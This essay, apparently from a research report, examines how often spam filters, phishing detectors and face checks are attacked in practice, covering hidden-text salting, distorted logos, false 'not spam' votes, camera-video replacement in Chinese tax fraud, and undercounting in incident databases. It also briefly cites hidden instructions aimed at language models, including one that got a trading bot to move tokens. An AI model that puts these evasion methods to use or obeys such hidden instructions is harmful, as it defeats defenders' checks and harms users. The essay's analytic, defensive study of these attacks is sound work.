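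Spammers can create the same kind of gap with ordinary formatting code. Most commercial email uses HTML, the language of web pages, and CSS (cascading style sheets), which controls how the text looks. A sender can make words invisible by setting their size to zero, giving them the colour of the background or placing them in a box with no width. Security researchers call this hidden text salting. *Too salty to handle*, by the network company Cisco's security research group, Talos, reports on its use in attacks from March 2024 to July 2025.

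The simplest use of hidden text is to break up words that a filter might look for. iHLS's *How Hackers Use Hidden Text in Emails to Bypass Security Filters* gives the example of an email that displays "WELLS FARGO" but whose code contains "WEqcvuilLLS FAroyawdRGO". A rule that searches the code for the bank's name won't find it, and a filter that counts words will find only fragments it has never processed before, which are of little help in classifying the email. Phishers broke up "Norton LifeLock" in the same way with zero-width characters.

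Others add innocent text. In a phishing email that imitated the health insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield, Cisco Talos found an invisible line advertising "FOUR yummy soup recipes". This resembles the good-word attacks in the research literature, but hiding the words removes one of the attacker's main difficulties, which is that readers would notice them. Without feedback, Lowd and Meek's attack needed at least 112 added words, and a reader would notice that many irrelevant words in an advertisement for watches.

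Hidden text can also cause a system to misidentify an email's language. One phishing email that imitated the retailer Harbor Freight displayed English text but also contained hidden French words. According to Cisco Talos, the French words made Microsoft's software record the wrong language in the message's header. A filter that applied its English rules only to mail labelled as English would then not apply them to this email. This is some of the best evidence that hidden text affects a commercial system, though it doesn't show that the error helped the email get delivered.

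Phishers inserted meaningless comments into HTML attachments, between the pieces of an encoded web address. A browser ignores the comments and assembles the address, but a scanner that reads the file without running it may fail to do so. Cisco Talos found this kind of meaningless content, called salt, most often in the body of the email. It was more common in attachments than in headers or in preheaders, the short previews that appear next to a subject line.

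### How common is hidden text, and does it help?

Cisco Talos had observed an increase in hidden text salting by January 2025. Its researchers later searched emails from 30 July to 1 September 2025 for a few settings that indicate hidden content, such as a font size of zero, and found them far more often in spam and other malicious mail than in ham.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Legitimate senders use the same settings for other purposes, such as hiding the tiny images that track whether someone has opened a newsletter, or including separate layouts for phones and computers. The count therefore includes hidden content that wasn't meant to deceive a filter. The emails were also ones that Cisco's customers had reclassified, so they weren't a representative sample of all mail. Some of the spam had presumably got past Cisco's product at first, but hidden text may not have been the reason.

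Cisco Talos writes that inserting random characters between important keywords, a form of salting, significantly increases a campaign's success rate. But in the same article it calls the effect of salting on email defences "underexplored", which fits its evidence better. Cisco also sells a product against such attacks. In an independent experiment by Salman and colleagues, invisible characters in text messages roughly halved the share of spam that three phone apps detected. This supports Cisco's claim, but those apps are much simpler than a large provider's email defences.

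Cisco Talos recommends removing invisible text before the filter reads a message, and treating its presence as a warning sign. A provider can't block every email with hidden content without also blocking many newsletters. Removing the text is also difficult, because there are many ways to hide it and a filter has to work out what each email program will display. The problem matters more as providers add language models, since invisible text can also carry instructions for them.

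Cisco Talos' *CSS abuse for evasion and tracking* also describes senders who used CSS to track what recipients did with an email. This tracking could show spammers which versions of a message had reached a reader, and Graham-Cumming's 2004 experiment depended on similar feedback. Cisco Talos doesn't report that spammers used the tracking to improve their evasion.

### Text that the filter can't read

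The image spam of the mid-2000s put the advertisement in a picture, so a text filter had almost nothing to analyze, or only some innocent words that the spammer had added. Random noise in the pictures helped spammers get past signatures of known images. A signature is a short code calculated from a file. If it depends on the exact contents, changing a few dots in the picture produces a new one, so spammers could send the same advertisement in thousands of slightly different versions.

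By August 2007, spammers were using PDF files as well as images to get around filters that read text, according to Georgia Tech's *GTISC and ARC Researchers Collaborate to Develop Next-Generation Spam Filters*. They also sent spam from "fresh" machines every day, so blacklists were soon out of date. The university had an interest in stressing the weakness of existing filters, because it was presenting research by Ramachandran and his colleagues, who wanted to identify spammers by their sending behaviour instead.

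Providers kept adding the defences that Biggio and Roli describe, which is indirect evidence that image spam worked. They probably wouldn't have done so if their text filters had been catching the messages. But this doesn't show what share of image spam got through.

### What phishers did to their pages

Phishers still distort images to mislead software, now mostly on the web pages their messages link to. Apruzzese and colleagues studied these distortions with help from a security company that sells a phishing detector. The detector analyzes screenshots with several image classifiers that, among other things, identify logos, compare pages visually and detect forms. Pages with uncertain results go to human analysts.

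In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. Apruzzese and colleagues considered only those connected with the 40 websites that phishers imitated most, and the detector had given uncertain results for 9,174 of these. Two of the researchers checked the screenshots for possible adversarial examples and stopped after 4,600 pages, when they had found 100.

| Tactic | Number of pages |
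|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login wording | 6 |
| Masking (covering part of the page) | 3 |

The numbers add up to 147 because some pages used more than one tactic. Most of the tactics make it harder to tell which company the page imitates. This matters because a typical detector of this kind has to identify the brand before it can check whether the page is at one of that brand's real addresses.

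Some tactics work against optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of letters into text and needs clear edges and complete shapes. Blurring softens the edges, cropping cuts off parts of letters, and masking covers them. People can still recognize the name from the colours and context. Disguised login wording, such as "Passwrd", works against the text search that follows OCR. Even if the software reads the letters correctly, a search for "password" finds nothing.

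Logo recognition usually compares an image with stored examples and accepts a match if the two are similar enough. Stretching or blurring a logo can lower the similarity below that threshold, and a different logo may not match any stored example. Some phishers simply left out the logo or the company's name, and six pages had neither. Yuan and colleagues' results for pages made by real phishers suggest that such changes may make a page somewhat less convincing.

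None of these tactics requires a model or a gradient, although Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that gradients were used from the finished pages alone. Phishers had used similar tricks against OCR for decades. The researchers' selection was partly a matter of judgement, but they published screenshots of all 100 pages, so others can check it.

The detector was uncertain about the other 4,500 pages because they were unlike anything in its training data. For instance, some companies had a new logo or, like Netflix, kept changing their background. Only about 2% of the uncertain pages that the researchers inspected looked like deliberate evasion. If the rest of the 9,174 were similar, the total would be about 200, or at most 0.1% of the pages that the detector analysed that month.

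This is not an estimate of how many phishers evaded the detector, because a page that fooled it completely would have received a confident verdict of "harmless" and would never have reached the analysts. The sample also leaves out pages that the detector confidently blocked despite their tricks. The 100 pages avoided an automatic block, but an analyst could still recognize them as phishing.

### Has anyone poisoned a filter?

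Raff and colleagues searched for real cases in which an attacker with black-box access had poisoned a model, but found none. They suspected this was because such attacks are so difficult. Google's and Microsoft's accounts and the votes that Ramachandran and colleagues analysed seem to contradict them.

Part of the conflict is about definitions. Raff and colleagues describe a black-box attacker as someone who can change data only before it reaches the system. A spammer who files false reports fits this description. But they also describe adversarial attacks as using machine learning to trick the victim's model, and they leave out cases that relied only on human effort. Their example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to write racist messages.

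| Case | Who cast the false votes | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hotmail, lawsuit of 2010 | Hired people with millions of accounts | Microsoft unblocked the mail |
| Unnamed web mail provider, study of 2011 | Bots in hijacked accounts | Provider mislabelled spam, and spammers' addresses stayed in use longer |
| Gmail, 2017–18 | Not stated | None published |

The rule about human effort might exclude the Hotmail case, although the defendants allegedly also used software to create their accounts. It wouldn't exclude the bots. No attacker in the three cases is known to have used machine learning. Whether attackers use it matters to a company deciding if it needs a model that resists computed attacks. It matters less to a mail provider, because a false label has the same effect on its filter whether it came from a hired worker, a simple script or an optimization program.

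Raff and colleagues also looked in places where these cases were unlikely to appear. They relied mainly on ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and added well-known papers whose authors had called their attacks practical. The Hotmail lawsuit is about ten years older than the catalogue. The study of hijacked accounts appeared at a conference on email abuse, and Bursztein described the attempts on Gmail in a blog post.

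They also dropped any ATLAS case without another detailed account, which may be why one possible example is missing. According to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers at the security company McAfee found that someone had used a program to create many mutated versions of a ransomware file. The files were on VirusTotal, a service through which antivirus companies share suspicious files. Some didn't run but were still classified as the same ransomware. AVID lists this as poisoning. Leaving it out was reasonable, because it may only mean that antivirus products recognize broken copies of a known file, and it isn't obvious who would profit from that.

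The accounts also differ in whether they report attempts or successes. Google reported only attempts to shift Gmail's boundary between spam and legitimate mail. Microsoft described a success at Hotmail, but it depended on a decision by Microsoft's staff. Ramachandran and colleagues provide the best evidence that false votes changed how a provider treated spam. They show changes in the labels and in how senders were treated, but they don't show that a retrained model became less accurate.

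Raff and colleagues are right that there is no well-documented case of an outsider poisoning a spam filter with computed training examples, but outsiders do tamper with training data. Their estimate that poisoning makes up about 0% of inputs may be close enough for an average company. A web mail provider would do better to estimate the figure from its own users' reports.

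## What fraud cases show

Fraud leaves a better public record than spam. Someone who receives an unwanted advertisement loses a few seconds and has no reason to call the police, but a tax office or bank that pays the wrong person loses a definite sum and may need investigators and a court to recover it. Prosecutors who charge someone with fraud have to add up the losses and explain at least roughly what the defendant did, whereas Google never published what the attempts to skew Gmail's filter achieved.

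Many of the best-documented cases involve identity checks that use face recognition. A fraudster can beat a system that contains a learned model even when the model gives the right answer, so it helps to ask of each case whether the model made a mistake, whether the fraudster had to know how it worked, and whether a check without machine learning would have stopped him.

### Face recognition without a camera

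Chinese companies record their sales on official invoices, which the tax authority uses to track payments and catch tax evasion. Dishonest companies buy false invoices to claim expenses they never had. In January 2021, prosecutors in Shanghai announced that they had charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been selling false invoices since 2018.

The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* describes how the group bought high-definition photographs and personal details on an online black market. They used an app to turn each photograph into a video of the person nodding, shaking their head, blinking and opening their mouth. Face checks require such movements to confirm that a live person, not a photograph, is in front of the camera. The group then used a specially prepared phone that kept the camera off during the check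 and sent the tax platform the video instead. "The system accepted that I was in front of the camera," one suspect said. With the stolen identities, the group's shell company could issue false invoices to its clients.

The invoices had a total value of 500 million yuan, or $76.2 million. Sellers of false invoices earn a fee, not the amount printed on them, and the South China Morning Post put the group's gains only at "millions of yuan". Later accounts nevertheless treat the invoices' total value as the group's takings. According to MITRE's catalogue entry, the two fraudsters collected $77 million, and Raff and colleagues write that they obtained $77 million by invoicing the government.

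The state's loss is also much smaller than the value of the invoices, so the $77 million can be misleading. Yicai Global's *Tax, Finance Experts Suspected as Shanghai Cracks USD830 Million Fake Invoices Case* describes another Shanghai case, in which the invoices came to about 5.6 billion yuan. Investigators suspected the companies that used them of claiming a little over 15 million yuan in false tax refunds, or about 0.3% of the invoices' value. At the same rate, Wu and Zhou's invoices would have cost the state about $200,000, though this isn't an estimate of the real loss because the two cases involved different kinds of invoice.

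It's also uncertain which part of the check failed. The software that compared faces was probably right, because the video did show the person whose identity the group had stolen. The check wrongly concluded that this person was present, but that result may have come from a learned model or from a simple program that looked for the required movements. Either way, the fraudsters could succeed without knowing a model's parameters. They only had to know which movements the platform required, which any user could see, and how to replace the video from a phone's camera.

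The invoice sellers may not have needed to know that much themselves. *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件* (Yuan, 2021), a Shanghai newspaper report on what appears to be the same case, describes people who passed the face checks for the sellers. These people had done the same for other clients who wanted to get into payment, security and shopping apps. The authorities held the people who passed the checks liable for violating citizens' personal data.

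### Bad design or a model's mistake?

Raff and colleagues consider the tax fraud an example of poor system design because the government used face recognition when more reliable methods existed. They suggest fingerprints or, better, registering people in person and giving each a cryptographic key, a secret code for signing later requests. A fraudster could not produce that signature from a stolen photograph.

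This is convincing as advice about what to buy. A face recognition model that resisted every known adversarial example would still have accepted a realistic video of the right person. It would have been more useful to check that the video came from the phone's camera, which is an ordinary software security measure.

Criminals have also issued false invoices worth far more without deceiving a face check. Chen (2023) reports in *Chinese Police Crack Country's First Case of Issuing Fake Invoices Through Hacking* that a gang broke into a computer system and inflated a company's recorded stocks of refined oil so that the company could issue invoices for oil it didn't have. Those invoices came to more than 100 billion yuan, 200 times as much as Wu and Zhou's. In the 5.6-billion-yuan case, the main suspects were finance and tax professionals who set up layers of companies in several regions.

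Although a better design existed, Wu and Zhou did attack the automated check, and they could issue their invoices because it wrongly accepted their videos. If a learned model made that judgement, its mistake led to the loss, which would count in full under Raff and colleagues' own equation. Under their alternative, every company owner would have to visit an office, where a clerk might accept a forged identity card, and criminals could still steal keys or pay people to lend them.

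The case is also evidence of how common such attacks are, since it is the only one of Raff and colleagues' eight cases in which criminals deceived an automated check to make money. Most of the others involved researchers.

### A man in wigs

During the Covid-19 pandemic, California's unemployment office used a private company, ID.me, to verify the identity of people who claimed benefits. Claimants submitted an identity document and a selfie, and ID.me's system compared the two faces.

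According to MITRE, Eric Jaklitsch, of New Jersey, got past ID.me's identity checks with fake driver's licences that combined other people's details with photographs of himself in different wigs. For each selfie, he wore the wig from the licence. The face comparison was correct, because both pictures showed Jaklitsch, but ID.me wrongly accepted the forged licences. A learned model was probably involved in this mistake, since MITRE's references include an ID.me document about using machine vision to verify identity documents. Jaklitsch only had to know that his selfie should match his licence, which is obvious to anyone who uses the service.

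The known size of the fraud grew after the indictment. The Sacramento Bee's *Zookeeper, Chauffeur Among 78 Phony IDs Used By Man In Benefits Scam* reported at the time of the indictment that the defendant had filed 78 false claims and received $900,000. By his sentencing in May 2023, prosecutors had found at least 180 claims, filed between October 2020 and December 2021. In *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of California said he had sought over $7.5 million and caused at least $3.4 million in actual losses. The state's bank mailed debit cards to addresses he controlled, and he used them to withdraw the money from cash machines.

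The sentence of six years and nine months also covered a second fraud, against a loan programme for small businesses. The programme required very little documentation, and applicants mainly had to declare that their information was true. Jaklitsch and any accomplices applied in July and August 2020 and received over $1.2 million. The prosecutors mention no face check for these loans. He seems to have been looking for programmes that paid out easily. He could pass the face check in the first fraud with a wig, so it did little to deter him.

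Someone who read the claims might have stopped some of them. One was from a "children's zoo caretaker" who claimed to earn $124,000 a year, and another was from an "aqua fitness instructor" on $105,000. A rule could have sent claims with unusual salaries to a clerk without any machine learning. But Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, one of the programmes he claimed from, was largely for self-employed people, who had no employer to confirm their income.

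Other simple rules would have been less useful. A limit on the number of accounts per phone wouldn't have stopped Jaklitsch, who, according to ID.me, registered more than 300 devices and phone numbers in other people's names. ID.me cited him in defending an additional check meant to stop one attacker from enrolling under several identities. The argument is reasonable, although ID.me had an interest in defending its product. The same man had to appear in all those selfies, and face-comparison software can search for him among millions of users far faster than clerks can. In this case, adding machine learning might have been a better remedy than reducing it.

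An internal ID.me investigation did identify Jaklitsch, and the company referred him to federal authorities. Techdirt's *ID.me Doesn't Have Enough Humans To Backstop Its AI* notes that ID.me presented this as proof of how well its systems work. That is generous, since California still paid dozens of his claims. Techdirt also describes glitches that cut people off from their payments, so a stricter check would have harmed legitimate claimants too. Both kinds of error can be serious in a benefits system, unlike in a spam filter. The fraud cost about $19,000 per claim filed, and an unemployed person who is wrongly rejected may be unable to pay the rent.

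MITRE added the ID.me case to its catalogue in 2023, but it isn't among Raff and colleagues' eight cases, perhaps because they excluded attacks that relied only on human effort.

### Face videos for a few yuan

The service the Shanghai fraudsters used was already cheap in 2021. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* gives prices of 30 to 250 yuan (about $5 to $38) for defeating face checks. Xinhua's *多地现“变脸”诈骗案* (2022) reports that a gang in Hefei, which police broke up in April 2021, charged only 2 to 10 yuan per video because the videos were easy to make. Traders sold the raw material in sets that included both sides of a person's identity card, a photograph of the person holding it, and a selfie.

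At these prices, even small thefts can be profitable. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people and used face-swapping software to get into 23 accounts on a financial platform. He stole 15,996 yuan, an average of about 695 yuan per account. If he had bought videos at 10 yuan each and only one in 20 had worked, each account would have cost him 200 yuan, not counting the personal data. This calculation also leaves out the risk of prison, and he was sentenced to four and a half years.

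Such cases have continued in 2026. OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Used for Large-Scale Identity Fraud in China* (2026) reports that police in Qingdao broke up a network that had made over 50,000 face videos for opening fake accounts and running scams. At the Hefei gang's prices, those videos would have sold for 100,000 to 500,000 yuan. OECD's *AI Deepfake Technology Used in Bank Fraud Scheme in China* (2026) describes a student in Changsha who bought face-forgery tools online and worked with fraud and money-laundering groups. They stole over 50,000 yuan through payment platforms. Both sources are weaker evidence than court papers because the OECD's monitor uses AI to summarize news reports, and its summaries don't identify the platforms or the exact checks that failed.

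Criminals outside China can buy similar tools. MITRE lists ProKYC, a program that creates a fake identity document and a matching selfie video for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and other financial services. Security researchers found criminals selling it in 2024. MITRE classes this as an incident, but in its summary it doesn't name any exchange that lost money.

These fraudsters used machine learning to deceive a machine-learning check, which the spammers who filed false "not spam" reports aren't known to have done. However, a face-swapping program is trained to produce a convincing face, not to find the errors of a particular model, and the buyer doesn't need gradients or a copy of the check. Criminals seem willing to use machine learning once someone sells it as a cheap product, which fits the economic explanation for the gap between research and practice.

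Some fraudsters don't need deepfakes. 404 Media's *Inside the Face Fraud Factory* describes an underground site that sells videos of real people looking into the camera, blinking and turning their heads in each direction. MITRE recommends software that detects deepfakes by signs such as unnatural facial movements, but this wouldn't help against a recording of a real person, who moves naturally.

### Ratings as a weapon

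Attackers can also gain money or advantage by abusing feedback, often without deceiving a learned model. In 2017, users of the online forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Google's and Apple's app stores to try to lower its ranking. Bursztein calls this one of the most egregious such attempts Google saw that year.

If an app has 20,000 ratings that average four stars, another 5,000 one-star ratings lower the average to 3.4. Bursztein doesn't report how far CNN's rating fell or how long the effect lasted. There is no sign that the ratings retrained a model, but they could have done harm just by lowering the average.

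Bursztein also shows a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. The post is evidence that criminals discussed the idea, but not that it worked. In one method he describes, attackers promote someone else's content with fake likes so that the platform punishes the owner for cheating. He therefore advises platforms to check whether feedback is authentic and to combine it with other evidence before they penalize anyone.

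A Chinese court case shows how feedback abuse can make money. Li (2013), in *恶意差评”风行 再敲电子证据警钟*, reports that a court in Hangzhou convicted 12 "malicious reviewers" of extorting online sellers. Li also interviewed a seller whose first customer left a bad review and then demanded 200 yuan to change it. The threat worked because shoppers rely on reviews. The money came directly from the seller, so the reviewer didn't need to influence any software.

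The table compares the cases. The checks in the last column are possible remedies, and no one has tested them against these attackers.

| Case | Did a learned model make a mistake? | What the attacker had to know | A check without machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai tax invoices | Possibly, in judging that a live person was present | The requested movements and how to replace the camera's video | In-person registration and a signing key |
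| ID.me | Probably, in accepting forged licences | That the selfie had to match the licence | A clerk's review of implausible claims |
| Nanjing and Changsha thefts | Probably | How to use face-swapping software | A security key that the thief didn't have |
| CNN's app | No sign of it | That ratings affect an app's ranking | A pause on new ratings during a sudden flood |
| Hangzhou extortion | No | That sellers fear bad reviews | Hiding a disputed review until someone has examined it |

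### Why card fraud is missing

Banks use learned models to decide which card payments to block, and thieves have a reason to mislead those models. But Raff and colleagues mention such attacks only as a plausible scenario, and none of their eight cases involves a card payment.

One reason may be that when a bank refunds a stolen payment, the cardholder usually has no further loss to sue over, and so has little reason to find out why the bank's model let the payment through. The bank may know, but publishing the details would help other thieves. It would also go against Bursztein's advice that companies reveal as little as possible to people who probe their classifiers.

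The bank may also be unable to tell whether a thief was trying to mislead its fraud model. Suppose a thief suspects that a $900 payment would be blocked, so he makes three $300 payments at shops the cardholder often uses. If all three go through, the bank's records show three fraudulent payments, but not whether he chose the amounts to avoid a block or simply bought what he wanted.

A prosecution may not fill this gap, because the court has to establish that the defendant stole the money, but not how he got past the software. Even in the ID.me case, the U.S. Attorney's Office said only that Jaklitsch had "submitted false information to ID.me", and its announcement of his sentence didn't mention the wigs.

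## How many attacks go unrecorded

Public accounts of an attack often leave out the method, as in the ID.me case. Databases of AI incidents rely largely on announcements and news stories, so a small number of recorded attacks may partly reflect what officials and reporters chose to mention.

### What the databases contain

In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. It held over 1,600 reports. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and one for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. Even if all eight were separate attacks, they would make up only 0.5% of the reports.

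Keyword searches miss attacks that reporters describe in different words. Headlines about the Hotmail lawsuit referred to "circumventing" and "gaming" the filter, so a search for one term could easily miss stories that used the other.

Musser, Spring and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, looked at intent instead. Their report came out of a July 2022 workshop organized by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford policy centre. In September 2022 they found only four incidents in the database labelled "deliberate or expected", none of which concerned a spam filter. One was a clear case of poisoning, which affected image results for "Jewish baby stroller". The others were a 2010 stock market crash, a blockchain problem that didn't involve AI, and a deepfake made to warn the public about deepfakes.

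The AI Incident Database has grown a lot since then. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, describes it as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports and writes that it recorded more incidents in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. By mid-November 2026, its highest incident number was 1828. That figure can't be compared with the 1,600 reports of 2022, because several reports can describe the same incident.

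Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) sorted the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 into ten themes. The largest was scams and impersonation, with 27 incidents, and none was for attacks on filters or similar systems. At least two incidents were deliberate attempts to mislead an AI system: a hidden instruction in a Brazilian court petition, and a Morse code message that got a trading bot to transfer $200,000 in tokens. Both targeted systems that follow written instructions, not filters.

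Atherton warns against treating the themes as a measure of how often harms occur. The batch contains many incidents from Kosovo, for example, because he went back through local news there. Someone who read old lawsuits against spammers could add a similar cluster of attacks on filters.

A bigger database isn't necessarily more complete. The OECD's incident monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December 2026, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. But its entries come from news articles and include disputes such as a lawsuit over the data used to train ChatGPT.

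MITRE's ATLAS is more relevant because it specializes in attacks on AI systems. It had 15 case studies in September 2022, according to Musser and colleagues, and three years later it had 33, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). EC-Council, a security training organization, has since put the number at 57. Some of the cases are demonstrations by researchers, so EC-Council's description of them as "real-world case studies" is too generous. Of the 15 cases in 2022, Musser and colleagues thought only Tay, the Microsoft chatbot, resembled both a real attack and a type that researchers study.

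In September 2025, MITRE began to grade the evidence for each attack technique. A technique is graded "feasible", for example, if it has worked in a research or academic setting. Cunningham (2026) reports that users can now filter the catalogue by grade. But MITRE grades techniques, not cases, so the grades don't show how many of the 57 cases were crimes.

### Six reasons to discount a case

Raff and colleagues tried to separate real attacks from demonstrations. They called a case "real-world" if it happened outside academia, the target organization didn't want it, and the perpetrator meant to cause harm. They then listed six reasons to doubt that a published case shows a serious risk, and applied them to eight cases.

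Four of the eight cases have come up already: the tax invoices in Shanghai, the patterned hat, the copied Proofpoint filter, and the antivirus product Cylance. In the other four, researchers copied a translation service by querying it, a face recognition company left its training data and code open to anyone, researchers played a sound that made a voice check accept the wrong speaker, and Google accused Microsoft's Bing of copying its search results.

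| Reason to discount the case | Cases |
|---|---|
| The attacker had an easier way to reach the same goal | Hat |
| The attack wouldn't achieve what a real attacker wants | Translation service, hat, Proofpoint, voice check |
| The defender could largely prevent it without machine learning | Tax invoices, voice check |
| It took place only in an academic setting, without a full system | Translation service, hat, voice check |
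| Academics simulated a real attack or tested a real product, without malice | Translation service |
| Someone reported the weakness to the company, which acted on it | Cylance, face recognition data, Proofpoint |

The search results case is the only one to which none of the six objections applies. Microsoft denied copying the results in the way Google described, and Raff and colleagues note that neither side needed machine learning. The total is zero under a strict definition that also requires the attacker to use machine learning.

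But some of the objections are irrelevant to whether an attack took place. The tax fraud was real, even if a better-designed system could have prevented it. The objections that matter for counting incidents are that the work was academic, that nobody meant harm, or that someone reported a weakness before any known misuse. Excluding cases on only those grounds leaves two, the tax invoices and the search results. Including demonstrations against commercial products and exposed data brings the total to five, and also including purely academic work brings it to all eight.

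The count depends just as much on which cases are included. Raff and colleagues excluded attacks carried out by humans alone, which ruled out Tay, the only case in the same catalogue that Musser and colleagues accepted. If such attacks count, the false votes at Hotmail and the attempts on Gmail belong on the list too. Counting every misspelled or padded spam message would make the list impossible to complete.

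### Why an attack can go unnoticed

A filter flags a message when it finds something suspicious. If an attack succeeds completely, the filter records the message as harmless, and the provider has no particular reason to look at it again.

Random checks of delivered mail find few computed attacks if such attacks are rare. Suppose a provider's staff check 1,000 randomly chosen delivered messages a day, and one in 100,000 delivered messages got through because of a computed attack. The staff would see such a message about once every 100 days, and they would still have to recognize it as an attack.

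Users report some of the spam that filters miss, so ordinary spam rarely goes entirely unreported. But a report shows only that the filter made a mistake, not how the sender caused it. With phishing, the people who were fooled are the least likely to report the message, at least until they notice a loss.

Retraining a spam filter can remove the evidence of an attack. Musser and colleagues point out that weaknesses may be short-lived when a company continuously updates its model. If a victim complains in March about an email from January, the current filter may block that email. In that case, investigators can reproduce the mistake only if the company kept the old version.

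Poisoning is easy to confuse with concept drift, the gradual loss of accuracy when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. In *Security of Machine Learning* (Biggio, Carlini and colleagues), a report on a 2022 research seminar, Fabio Pierazzi describes how quickly even the best detectors of Android malware lose accuracy when researchers test them on later programs. If a spam filter's miss rate rises from 1% to 1.3% after retraining, the cause could be false labels, a new kind of advertisement or a change in who uses the service.

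Companies also mistake some drift and errors for attacks. One practitioner interviewed for *Why do so?* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) described what looked like poisoning, in which one very common family of malware had made a newly trained model worse than the old one. The cause turned out to be a badly configured filter. Better investigation would therefore remove cases from the record as well as add them.

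### Calculation or guesswork?

Even when investigators have a message that got through, they may not be able to tell how the spammer wrote it. Suppose a spam advertisement contains the words "agenda", "minutes" and "regards". The spammer could have calculated that these words lower the filter's spam score most or copied them from an office email, and the message would be the same either way.

Apruzzese and colleagues faced this problem with the phishing pages they examined. They wrote that they could be completely certain someone had used gradients only by asking the attacker, and compared this to a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a proof that is practically impossible to provide. They suggested that digital forensics could help, and cited two recent papers that applied it to adversarial machine learning.

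A provider may learn more from an attacker's earlier attempts than from the finished message. An attacker who can see a model's scores but not the model itself can estimate its gradient by changing one feature at a time and recording how the score changes. To test 200 words this way, the attacker would send the original message and 200 nearly identical versions. A working group at the seminar Biggio and colleagues describe noted that many slightly altered copies of the same input can be a sign of this method. A provider that kept the messages could look for such a series.

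This would work only against attackers who test on the provider's own system. A spammer who builds a substitute model can make the 200 changes on his own computer and send only the final version. A spammer who tries one word after another by hand, without calculating anything, would leave a similar trail.

Investigators can also compare many successful messages. If they all contain the same odd pattern of changes, one program probably produced them, as Berlin of Sophos expected. But a program that shuffles words at random can also leave a pattern, so the pattern is better evidence of automation than of a gradient-based attack. A seized computer containing the program and its records would be much stronger evidence, but police have little reason to look for them if they can already prove the fraud.

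When investigators suspect poisoning, they can work backwards from the filter's mistake. They can divide the suspicious training messages into ten groups and retrain the filter ten times, leaving out a different group each time. If a company's newsletter reaches the inbox only when one group is left out, the messages in that group caused the mistake. Honest users who disliked the newsletter could have had the same effect, so investigators would still need evidence of coordination, such as the shared voting patterns that exposed hijacked web mail accounts, to show that someone did it on purpose.

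Outside researchers also have trouble identifying what failed. Apruzzese and three colleagues at the seminar observed that someone who attacks a closed system often can't tell whether the model or another part of the system failed. The same is true of a victim who knows only that a fraudulent email arrived.

### What practitioners have seen

Surveys can reveal attacks that never reached the press, but few ask about actual incidents. Kumar and colleagues questioned 28 organizations in 11 industries in 2020. According to a summary by Apruzzese and colleagues, most participants didn't know how to respond to attacks on machine learning and worried mainly about poisoning. Anderson (2021), in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, cites an unnamed survey in which almost 90% of organizations were not equipped to protect their models. This may well be the same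 survey, since 25 of 28 would be 89%. An organization that can't protect its models probably can't detect most attacks on them either.

In an anonymous survey by Grosse and colleagues, 24 of 139 respondents who work with machine learning (17.3%) said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems or workflows. The figure is considerably lower after accounting for how they described these incidents.

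| What the 24 participants described | Number |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Other security problems, such as botnets | 4 |
| No details, or too few to classify | 9 |

Two of the three evasion reports concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused this intentionally. The third described job applicants who flooded a recruitment system to find out what worked. One of the two poisoning reports was vague. In the other, employees of a partner company stalled or sabotaged the labeling of training data because they felt threatened by automation.

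The survey therefore contains two clear cases of deliberate interference, neither by an outside criminal. Another participant, answering a later question, described a case much closer to spam, in which users tried different comments to learn what would trigger the company's abuse and spam models and then shared what they had learned. Grosse and colleagues did not count this among the five attacks, so their total depends on where in the questionnaire people mentioned an incident.

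Five attacks among 139 people is 3.6%. If the sample were random, the true share could be anywhere from about 1.5% to 8%. But Grosse and colleagues recruited people they knew and members of online groups, including one for a toolkit that tests models against attacks. That group's members probably recognize attacks more often than most.

Even a much lower share would imply that many incidents go unrecorded. If one in 100 practitioners had each seen a different deliberate attack, 100,000 practitioners would have seen about 1,000 attacks, compared with the 15 case studies in ATLAS at the time. The calculation only gives a sense of scale, because colleagues may have seen the same attack and the participants described little that resembled organized crime.

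Grosse and other researchers also interviewed 15 practitioners in a separate study. In the seminar report by Biggio and colleagues, she concluded from the two studies that evasion and poisoning occur in practice but did not yet seem frequent. Participants often confused attacks with accidental failures, and attacks on a model with attacks on the system around it.

Practitioners may also rule out attacks too quickly. The most common reason they gave Grosse and colleagues for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders couldn't get at their training data. This may be correct for a factory that trains a model on data from its own sensors, but it is wrong for a mail provider that learns from the "not spam" button, because users' clicks become training data.

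Later surveys cover other risks. Gartner's 2025 survey had more than twice as many respondents as the one by Grosse and colleagues, but its figure for attacks on AI applications through their prompts doesn't show how often attackers misled a filter.

### Why companies keep attacks to themselves

Musser and colleagues say MITRE's catalogue is likely a "severe undercount" of attacks on deep learning systems, because companies don't want to draw attention to them. They don't estimate how many are missing. Their judgement carries some weight because the workshop included people from security companies, AI developers and government, and two of the authors had worked on AI security at MITRE. But many participants also stood to benefit professionally from more attention to AI security.

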